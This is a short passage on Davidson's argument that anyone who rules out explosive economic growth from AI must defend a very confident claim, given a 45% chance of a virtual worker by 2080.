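People who dismiss explosive growth must defend their view too. Davidson argues that anyone who rules it out must reject every theory on which it is plausible, and that not knowing what drives growth doesn't justify doing so. Suppose a sceptic accepts his 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080 but puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1%. The sceptic must then give explosive growth only about a 2% chance even if such AI arrives. That is a very confident claim about an economy unlike any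 economists have studied.
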